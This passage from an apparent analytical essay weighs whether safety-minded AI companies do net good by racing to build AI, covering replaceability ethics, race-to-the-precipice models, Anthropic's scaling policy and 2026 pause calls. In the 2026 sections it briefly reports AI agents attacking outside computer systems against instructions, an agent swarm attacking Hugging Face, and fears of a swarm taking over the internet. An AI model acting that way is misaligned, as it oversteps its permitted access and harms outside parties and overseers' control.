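- Early researchers in recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work and then guidelines that prohibited some experiments.
- Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though a country might gain a competitive advantage from them. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

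Technologies can also arrive late even when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans.

Most of these examples are delays rather than permanent bans, but a delay is enough to disprove the stronger form of premise 1. They are weaker evidence that anyone could slow AI now. A regulator can refuse a vaccine trial before there is a product to sell, but AI companies already sell their models, and each improvement is useful by itself, so there is no obvious point at which a developer must stop and ask permission. Restraint can also do harm. If a strep vaccine would have worked, the ban on trials led to many deaths.

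Commercial pressure has also grown since Grace wrote in December 2022. Anthropic's valuation rose more than 350-fold between spring 2023 and its listing. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026), which supports a petition for "pacing the frontier", expresses concern that competition and debt are driving the two leading companies. OpenAI faced this pressure before it had a product. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Musk later wrote that the work needed billions a year. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised only about $135 million.

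Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat any pressure above zero as unlimited. They would then dismiss any rule that fails to stop every dangerous project and any delay that cannot last forever. Her objection is sound up to a point. Commercial pressure makes a long halt unlikely, but laws, public disapproval or researchers' refusals could still affect when AI arrives.

The other common reply is that China would carry on. Grace summarises the blogger Scott Alexander's version, in which a campaign to slow AI would mostly affect the United States, and criticism would discourage the most careful companies first, leaving the lead to reckless ones. She answers that if China is the only reason America doesn't legislate against AI risk, China could propose that both slow down and expect America to agree. Countries with very different cultures have also ended up with similar limits on other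 technologies, often without a treaty. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) adds that the AI itself may win this race, unlike an ordinary arms race, which one side can win.

Her last point will only restrain governments that believe it. The typical AI researcher in the surveys Grace cites saw a 5–10% chance of human extinction, and a government that accepted this figure might still take the risk if it expected to dominate its rivals should humanity survive. The China argument is therefore a serious reason to doubt that one country could stop AI alone, but a weaker reason to think that one company's choices don't affect when it arrives. If Chinese developers learn from American models and research, an American company that builds less slows them down too. Neither Altman's email nor Anthropic's essay includes an estimate of how much.

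The answer also depends on when the builder enters. Altman named a single rival in 2015, so a second well-funded laboratory changed the field a great deal. An engineer who joins Anthropic in 2026 becomes one of thousands of staff in an industry with several strong competitors. The claim that AI is coming regardless is more plausible now than it was in 2015, partly because people acted on it.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

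Even if the stronger form of premise 1 is true, and an equally capable group would replace any builder who stayed out, that would not obviously excuse building something dangerous.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this defence in a 1975 paper, which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist accepts that it would be better if the country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else would do it anyway. Glover points out that a hired killer or a guard at a gas chamber could say the same. Yet he finds the defence hard to refute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences, an approach he defends.

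Glover rejects the popular reply, "What if everyone did that?" The fair question is what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and that usually leads back to the original answer. He thinks side effects are a better reply. A scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, may change colleagues' minds, and can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Some effects grow as they spread, which he calls spirals. For example, when people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls and even fewer people buy it.

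Glover admits that side effects won't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have little influence by refusing, whereas a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. The founders of AI companies are closer to Russell, because when people known for their fear of AI decide to build it, they make the work more respectable and easier to recruit for.

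Glover also warns against counting small harms as zero. In his example, 100 bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so next time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any one villager, but the village still loses all its lunches. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm, as much as if he had stolen one whole lunch. Many companies that each bring AI forward by a few days could likewise share responsibility for the months lost in total.

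Other cases are harder because one person's choice really does change nothing. Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* that someone who judges acts only by their effects then seems unable to condemn any of these acts, even though together they do harm. Pinkert (2015) examines groups in this position in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*. For example, five AI companies could each truthfully say that the other four would go ahead anyway, and together they could build something that none of them wanted.

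Some critics think consequences are the wrong test. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover, objects that failing to do one's share can be unfair even when it burdens nobody. Bernard Williams imagined George, who can take a job at a chemical weapons factory that would otherwise go to someone far more zealous. George resembles a careful AI founder more than Glover's scientist does, because he would reduce the harm by accepting. Williams still thought George had a strong reason to refuse, since the work went against his deepest moral commitments.

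Glover is wary of this reasoning because other people may suffer so that George can avoid doing something he thinks is wrong. He separates judging a person from judging an act, so we can admire someone who refuses and still think the refusal was a mistake.

William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, accepts for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George but defends many other controversial jobs. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), he imagines an altruist who becomes a petrochemical engineer to donate her salary. Another engineer would have taken the job and emitted at least as much carbon dioxide, so nobody is worse off and the people helped by her donations are better off. He also points to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He does not extend the defence to jobs such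 as hit man or concentration camp guard.

This defence works better for an AI company's employees than for its founders. An engineer fills a job that already exists, but Altman and Anthropic's founders created new companies with thousands of new jobs. Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently, so they helped the Nazis less than they would have under someone else, but a company that wants to lead in AI can't deliberately make poor models.

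Even employees may not be fully replaceable. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had promoted the idea, argues that the true effect of taking a job is smaller than it looks, though nobody knows by how much. The employer might not find anyone else, and the person it chose first is probably better than the next candidate. The replacement also leaves another job unfilled, which someone else may then take. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this chain the "Iteration Effect". If taking a job appears to do great harm, and the true effect is half as large, the harm is still great. 80,000 Hours apologised for its earlier simplifications, which included using replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs, and added that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about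 to do it anyway.

Donors have particular reason to be careful with this argument because, as a critic of MacAskill notes on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, people can feel fully responsible for the good they do while sharing the blame for the harm. MacAskill treats the two differently because few other people would have made the same donations. But a donor with AI-derived wealth who takes full credit for the donations and almost no blame for the danger needs evidence that the danger would have come anyway.

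Replaceability therefore reduces the measured effect of an act. It can excuse the act only if the effect falls to almost nothing and only effects matter, and many moral views deny that only effects matter. To justify the work itself, a builder needs a reason in its favour. When protesters attacked Dow Chemical for supplying napalm to the American military in Vietnam, the company weighed their charges against what it saw as a duty to support the government and its soldiers, as Contakes and Jashinsky describe. That duty, if real, would have been a reason to make napalm even if no other firm could. Premise 2 has to supply a reason of that kind for careful AI builders.

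### What leading is supposed to achieve

Anthropic mainly argues that it needs frontier models for safety research. It expects the most serious problems to appear only in systems close to human ability, and says some safety methods do not work on small models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself to follow written principles. Anthropic also thinks only large models can provide convincing evidence that large models are dangerous. Ordinary customer access isn't enough for much of this work, because researchers need to retrain a model or examine its internal workings.

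These are good reasons for a safety researcher to want a frontier model, but they apply even if the researcher's employer is not in first place. Anthropic, for example, trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy the model only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Outsiders can do some of the safety work too. FAR.AI got Google to improve Gemini without building a rival to it, although FAR.AI would have needed far more access to study a model's inner workings.

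A leader might also set norms for the industry, for instance by showing that a company can publish its safety tests and still sell its models, but only if competitors copy it. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's essay, asks why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety research. He also complains that the essay does not discuss incentives, even though everyone from the founders to the funders will have strong reasons to speed up. The first objection also applies to a company that isn't leading, and rivals may watch a market leader more closely than a company in fourth place. But Anthropic needed to show why rivals would follow its example, and its essay does not.

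The case for leading is somewhat better when the aim is to inform lawmakers. The company with the most capable model can discover a new danger first and warn governments before competitors' models become as capable. Warnings from a company that sells the technology are also harder to dismiss as ignorant. But lawmakers have to take into account what the company stands to gain from the rules, and independent testers could provide much the same information if developers gave them early access to their models.

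Only a company in the lead can take extra time for safety and still release first. If it is six months ahead, it can use up to six months to test and fix a model. A company six months behind that did the same would end up a year behind. Whether a leader would use its time this way is a question for premise 4. The benefit is also limited by the size of the lead, so a company three weeks ahead would have at most three weeks for this work.

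Some supporters of careful builders also believe that the winner's values will shape the future. Grace describes arguing with friends who feared that a rival would permanently lock in poorly considered values, or ignore safety research done by others. She replied that any group with enormous intelligence at its disposal would probably have a similar chance of creating a good world, and that researchers who don't lead can still help whoever does. Her friends thought this too optimistic, and she accepted that the answer was complicated. kouteiheika instead worries that rich and powerful people will monopolise the technology. If that is the main threat, whether any company should have so much control matters more than which careful company leads.

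How much the leader matters also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic describes three scenarios. If safety is easy, the company says, its own actions matter much less. If safety is difficult but achievable, a careful leader could determine whether the outcome is good or catastrophic, and premise 2 is strongest here. If safety is practically impossible, a careful company that builds very advanced AI causes the same disaster as a careless one.

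In that last case, Anthropic says its role would be to gather evidence that safety methods cannot work and to "sound the alarm" so that the world stops. Much of that evidence might come from the company itself, which would then have to tell investors that its main product was too dangerous to develop further. The founders' pledge, the employees' pledged shares and the Public Benefit Fund would all lose value if investors believed that warning.

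## Whether a careful builder makes the race safer or faster

Even if someone is bound to build powerful AI, and it matters who leads, a careful company could do harm by joining the race. Its entry might speed up everyone else, or competition might make it less careful. The builders reject this in their third and fourth premises. Theorists have modelled such races for more than a decade, and their models can now be compared with the records of OpenAI and Anthropic.

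### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A weaker team can therefore beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.

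The race also depends on two other numbers. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more ability decides who wins and the less cutting corners on safety helps. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams start at the same level of safety, s, and neither knows either team's capability. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had an even chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/2. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(2e), and if that is 1 or more, both teams choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, where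 neither team can gain by changing its choice alone. With µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams settle at s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, all with µ = 1.

| Enmity | What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 1 | Only its own | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 67% | 75% | 83% |
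| 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Only its own | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger when teams know every team's capability or none, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, the effect depends on µ. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

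Information about capability raises the danger because a team that learns it is weak, or a leader that learns a rival is close, has a reason to drop precautions. It is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Enmity and µ determine whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's, as the lower half of the table shows. Frontier developers publish test scores with most releases, so their situation is probably closest to the case where teams know everyone's capability.

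Nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also gives every team the same values, which leaves out the careful builder. Armstrong and colleagues do not cover that case, but it can be worked out from their rules. Suppose one of two teams always chooses complete safety, with µ = 1, e = 1 and no information. If its rival chooses safety level s, the rival wins with probability 1 − s²/2. The rival does best by maximising s(1 − s²/2), which puts its safety at about 0.82. The rival then wins two-thirds of the time, and the risk of disaster is about 12%.

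That is far better than the 50% risk when both teams cut corners. But a team with no rival has no reason to cut safety, so on the same assumptions the careful entrant raises the risk from zero to 12%. If two ordinary teams are already racing, a careful third team leaves the risk at about 50%, because it almost never wins. The zero is unrealistic, since a real monopolist could be reckless or mistaken. Still, the exercise suggests that a careful entrant can do the most damage when it gives a lone developer a rival, and may do very little good when several teams are already racing.

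### Models in which carelessness can backfire

In that model a disaster ruins everyone equally, whereas *To regulate or not* (2019) puts the risk on the team that skips precautions. Teams race over many rounds and choose in each round whether to take precautions. Skipping them is cheaper and faster, but the risk to itself gives each team a selfish reason to be careful.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the chance that customers find out about a team's carelessness and refuse its products. Otherwise, teams share the market in proportion to their speed. A team that doubles its speed by skipping precautions would then get two-thirds of the market against one careful rival. Once the chance of exposure passes 25%, its expected share falls below the half it would have had by being careful. Anthropic's strategy depends on something like this, since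 it needs customers and recruits to notice and reward safety.

People may not respond to such risks as sensibly as the equations assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development. In every version, they often chose the unsafe option, even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90%. Players in an experiment have much less to lose than a company does, so this is weak evidence about executives. But it counts against assuming developers will be careful simply because an accident would hurt them.

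The models also leave open whether secrecy helps. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance of capabilities makes a race safer, though they admit that secrecy undermines the trust that agreements need. A careful builder who publishes evidence of danger informs the public but also tells rivals how close they are.

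### How much good entry has to do

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careless company leads the race and 6% if a careful one does. Without the careful company, the risk is 10%. If the careful company enters and has a 30% chance of leading, the risk falls by 1.2 percentage points, to 8.8% (0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 10%). But if its entry also speeds up the race, and that adds more than 1.2 points to the risk whoever leads, entry does net harm.

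The break-even point moves a lot with small changes to the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Added risk at which entry stops helping |
|---|---|
| The original example | 1.2 points |
| The careful company has only a 15% chance of leading | 0.6 points |
| Competition erodes its care, so the risk under its lead is 8% | 0.6 points |
| Its example also cuts the risk under careless leaders to 9% | 1.9 points |

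In the third row, premise 4 partly fails. The company is still more careful than its rivals, but half the benefit is gone. The last row is the best case for builders, because the company does good even when it loses.

A builder that is very confident in itself will estimate a much larger benefit. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrates Anthropic's position with an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds AI quickly and 60% if someone else does. With a 30% chance of leading, the benefit would be 6 percentage points. Another commenter guesses that Dario Amodei puts the risk under his own leadership below 1%. These are outsiders' guesses about what Anthropic believes, but any such calculation depends on how the builder rates its own judgement against its rivals', and most founders rate their own highly.

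Donations could in principle make up for some added risk. In the earlier example of AI safety spending, $1 billion cuts extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points, so offsetting one point would take $100 billion. By the informal estimate, a fifth of the Anthropic founders' pledge, about $24 billion at the listing price, will go to useful safety work. That would cut extinction risk by 0.24 points at the same rate, 0.024 points with Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, and 3.6 points with the most optimistic estimate, all before allowing for diminishing returns. A founder can't rely on later gifts to repair the harm if premise 3 turns out to be false.

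### What happened when careful builders entered

OpenAI's founders turned something close to a one-team race into a two-team race when they set up a counterweight to Google's DeepMind. That step looks worst in the model, unless the incumbent was already dangerous, as the founders believed.

According to TIME, Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter while he was a research executive there, presumably including the promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to success. He and six colleagues then left and started a competitor. This didn't break the promise, because the charter bound only OpenAI and nobody was close to success yet. But each group that distrusted the previous careful builder added another team to the race.

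OpenAI's founders had also tried to protect their company from commercial pressure by giving control to a nonprofit board. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, saying that it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable shares pushed back, and he returned within five days. In May 2024 Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, quit and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman accepted that the company had much more to do, and Leike joined Anthropic. The episode shows that investors and employees with a financial stake could overpower a structure meant to restrain them, which counts against premise 4. It doesn't prove that OpenAI had become careless, because the board never showed that the dispute was about a dangerous model.

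Anthropic has twice held back a finished model despite the commercial cost, first the original Claude in 2022 and then Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the Mythos delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post. Delaying a release gives rivals less to catch up to and defenders more time to prepare. But the company can keep training in the meantime, so holding a model back slows the race less than it appears to.

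Anthropic has kept releasing frontier models since then, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its listing. That autumn METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with their development, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI.

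In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) answers the charge that Anthropic only speeds up the race. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that safe practices are possible and market forces push others to copy them. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He gives no examples or numbers, and he has an obvious interest in making this claim, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry that competes so hard for staff.

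He also concedes the main point behind premise 3. The Race to the Top works better from first place, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but he does not estimate how much acceleration it has caused, so readers can't tell which side of the break-even point he thinks the company is on.

Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws its rivals into both races. Mowshowitz presents this as Amodei's own admission, which goes too far, because Amodei explicitly denies that the strategy means rushing to build before others do. But Mowshowitz makes good use of Amodei's remark that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company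 that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could keep some of the benefit while speeding up the race less.

### The promise to pause

The clearest test of premise 4 is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for dangerous models that the company first published in September 2023. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards. PC Gamer quotes the original text, which required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safety procedures.

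Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that promises binding only Anthropic made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Futurism, citing his interview with TIME.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the formal argument that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer stopped while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it makes no unconditional promise to meet the industry-wide standard.

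In the post that announced version 3, Anthropic (2026) also reviewed what the old policy had achieved. Within a few months of its publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require them. To meet its own rules, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content, and put the stricter safeguards into force in May 2025. This is better evidence for a race to the top than the recruitment story, because outsiders can check that the other frameworks exist. Even Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts it as an important success.

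Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a danger threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models had appeared by the time longer laboratory trials finished. Governments moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards were more than any single company could achieve. For example, a report by the research organisation RAND called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

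Version 3 still includes conditions under which Anthropic will delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes its lead is significant. If there is strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. If only one competitor adopts a better safety measure that is easy to copy, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

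That leaves out a close race against a careless rival, where a pledge matters most and Anthropic has not promised to delay at all. The rule for leaders also closely resembles the equilibrium in Armstrong and colleagues' model when everyone's capability is known. In that equilibrium, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by e, so it uses its lead to take precautions and takes fewer as the lead shrinks. A company that follows this rule behaves as the model predicts any rational competitor would, but premise 4 requires a company that is more careful than its competitors when care puts it at a disadvantage.

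The calculation with a fully careful team gives some support to both sides. A single rival raises its own safety from 0.5 to 0.82 once it knows that the careful team will keep its promise not to cut corners. With two rivals who are also racing each other, the promise changes almost nothing. Anthropic faces several rivals, which supports Kaplan's reasoning. But that reasoning is incomplete, because the company also had several rivals when it made the promise in 2023.

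Mowshowitz reads the change as Anthropic basically giving up hard commitments and asking people to trust its judgement of costs and benefits. But the company always described the policy as a living document, and it announced the change openly before reaching the levels at which the old rules would have been hardest to keep. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Every company already has that freedom, so it is less useful to outsiders than a duty to pause would be.

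### Calls to slow down in 2026

Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself* on 4 June 2026, calling on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause frontier development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its stock market listing a few days earlier. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's accompanying pledge, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep it because it applied only if every rival slowed too.

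Both leading companies paused some training that summer, after AI agents they were testing attacked outside computer systems against instructions. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited an open letter calling for companies to pace frontier development. The timing suggests that the incidents mattered at least as much. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything.

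On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace across the industry for two reasons. First, AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, a process called recursive self-improvement, and might outrun people's ability to understand it. Second, during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing would give companies time to make models safe without halting training.

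*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November. The essay proposed legislation and announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety work fell short. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

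The company has partly explained how it is using the time. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also set up restricted computer clusters to make its models harder to steal. Better protection against theft matters in a race because a rival that steals a model catches up without learning how to make it safe. But the models are also Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company with no interest in slowing down might do the same work.

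Critics doubt that the delay will have much effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. This is because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run is on hold. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favours a much longer slowdown. He expects the 14-day rule to have a larger effect. If Anthropic followed it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, he estimates that it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

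Tech Trenches adds that outsiders saw neither the original November schedule nor the standard for ending the delay. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was putting off a pretraining run by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties, so the delay is unlikely to be invented, but the company is still the only source for the dates. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

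The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, adding nearly $20 billion to the value of the founders' pledge. The rise is weak evidence about the delay itself, since investors already knew of the delay and index funds had to buy the stock that day. But it doesn't suggest that investors saw caution as expensive.

### Whether the pace was always a choice

Supporters can read the 2026 essays as a sign that the strategy is working as planned. In their view, Anthropic reached the frontier, saw the danger early and used its position to call for restraint. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying their safety was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He writes that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". On this view, it made sense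 to build quickly at first and slow down once the models were worth studying.

But in the same essay, Amodei also says that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that two years would halve the 10% risk in the break-even example. Each extra month would then reduce the risk by about 0.2 percentage points, so the careful company's entry would lose its 1.2-point benefit if it brought those critical levels forward by about six months. Nobody knows whether Anthropic has sped up AI by that much, but its founders helped to create the trend towards larger models, so six months is not absurd.

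Amodei could answer that months lost before 2023 were nearly worthless. This may be right for experiments on models, but governments and outside safety researchers need calendar time however capable the models are. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, one of its complaints was that governments had moved slowly while AI advanced rapidly, a gap that a developer widens by speeding up AI progress.

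The essays also weaken the claim that AI is coming regardless. In 2025 Amodei compared AI progress to a bus that people could steer but not stop. By November 2026 he was writing that companies also had to slow down, though he still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable. If a company can delay its next model by six weeks and stay in the race, and a law could delay every company's models for longer, then the pace of AI progress has always depended partly on what companies and governments choose. Competition made some of those choices harder, and Anthropic, as one of the leading companies, was part of that competition.

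RogerDearnaley thinks Anthropic is consistent in asking for rules that slow everyone while refusing to stop alone. If a less careful company would take the lead, leaving the race could well increase the risk. This is a reasonable defence of staying in the race in 2026, though it depends on rivals already being close behind. It does much less to justify entering in the first place, because it leaves out whatever speed Anthropic's entry added, which leaving in 2026 would not undo.

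Lifland disputes even the case for continuing, and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

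## Why a worried donor would own shares in an AI company

A donor can help to build AI by investing in the companies that develop it. Jaan Tallinn put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups in the hope of steering AI towards safety, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). He invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first investment round, while also giving money to groups that fear the technology both companies are building.

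Donors worried about AI risk defend owning shares in AI companies in several ways. Their ownership may keep out investors who care less about safety, or give them a say in what the company does. They may also expect the shares to pay most in the situations where AI safety most needs money. These defences rest on different assumptions about how easily AI companies can raise money, some of which conflict.

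### Displacing money that doesn't care

Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round, and the part Tallinn invested did not come from an ordinary venture capitalist.

But the venture capitalist still has the money and can buy into the next round or back a rival. Displacement changes what a company does only if capital is scarce, because then the company has to make concessions to get the donor's money. A founder with one offer may accept an investor's conditions about safety, but a founder with ten can choose the offer with the fewest conditions.

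Economists have studied a similar question about investors who refuse to own shares in tobacco or oil companies. These investors could hurt a company by raising its cost of capital, the return that investors require before they will put money in. If enough of them avoid the shares, the price falls until others will buy. The company then has to offer a higher return on new money, so some of its projects are no longer worth doing.

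Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how much investors raise an American company's cost of capital by refusing to hold its shares. The effect depends on how much money the objecting investors have (less than 2% of the market's wealth), how many companies they avoid (about a quarter), and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest of the market. The match is close enough that other investors will readily swap one for the other. The cost of capital therefore rises by only 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), which would add $44,000 a year to the cost of financing a $1 billion data centre.

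A trade group for responsible investing counts far more money as socially conscious. Even with its figures, the effect is only 8 basis points, or $800,000 a year on the same data centre, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that objectors would need more than 80% of the market to make a significant difference. They also found that joining or leaving the index behind the largest social index fund had little effect on companies' share prices.

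People usually cite this result as a reason not to bother selling shares, but it applies to buying them too. A donor who buys Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq gives the company almost no help, because the money goes to whoever sold them. The purchase also doesn't displace any investor who matters to the company.

In a start-up's first round, by contrast, the company itself receives the money, there are few possible buyers, and no other share is a close substitute. Tallinn's money could therefore have mattered far more to Anthropic at the start than any purchase of its listed shares in 2026. But if Anthropic could not easily have replaced that money, he also helped a new competitor enter the AI race. A donor can't easily argue both that others would have invested anyway, so the investment did not speed up AI, and that the company needed the money badly enough to change its behaviour.

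Tallinn relies mainly on the first argument. In an online exchange with critics, he wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that Anthropic would have raised as much without him, perhaps at a better price. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that he sped up AI, but it also suggests that displacement would achieve little. He did suggest one benefit. As he understood it, the founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy, so they may have valued his money more than someone else's.

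If so, the benefit was probably short-lived. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, soon invested about $500 million in Anthropic, four times the size of the first round, and Google had put in $300 million by the spring of 2023. In 2026 Tallinn estimated that the world was spending roughly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, which is more per hour than the $100 million he was known to have spent on start-ups in total.

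Berk and van Binsbergen recommend financing worthwhile projects that ordinary investors refuse because the projects would lose money. Such projects exist only if an investor willing to accept the loss pays for them. In AI, they might be independent tests of models or security tools with no paying customers. Financing them is close to making a grant and very different from buying part of a company that will be worth $1.5 trillion.

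### What Tallinn's influence achieved

An investor with a large stake may get a board seat, which carries a vote on the company's main decisions, or become a board observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote. Both roles give the investor early information about the company's plans. Berk and van Binsbergen think concerned investors do more good by using their votes than by selling their shares, since the buyer will probably care less than they do.

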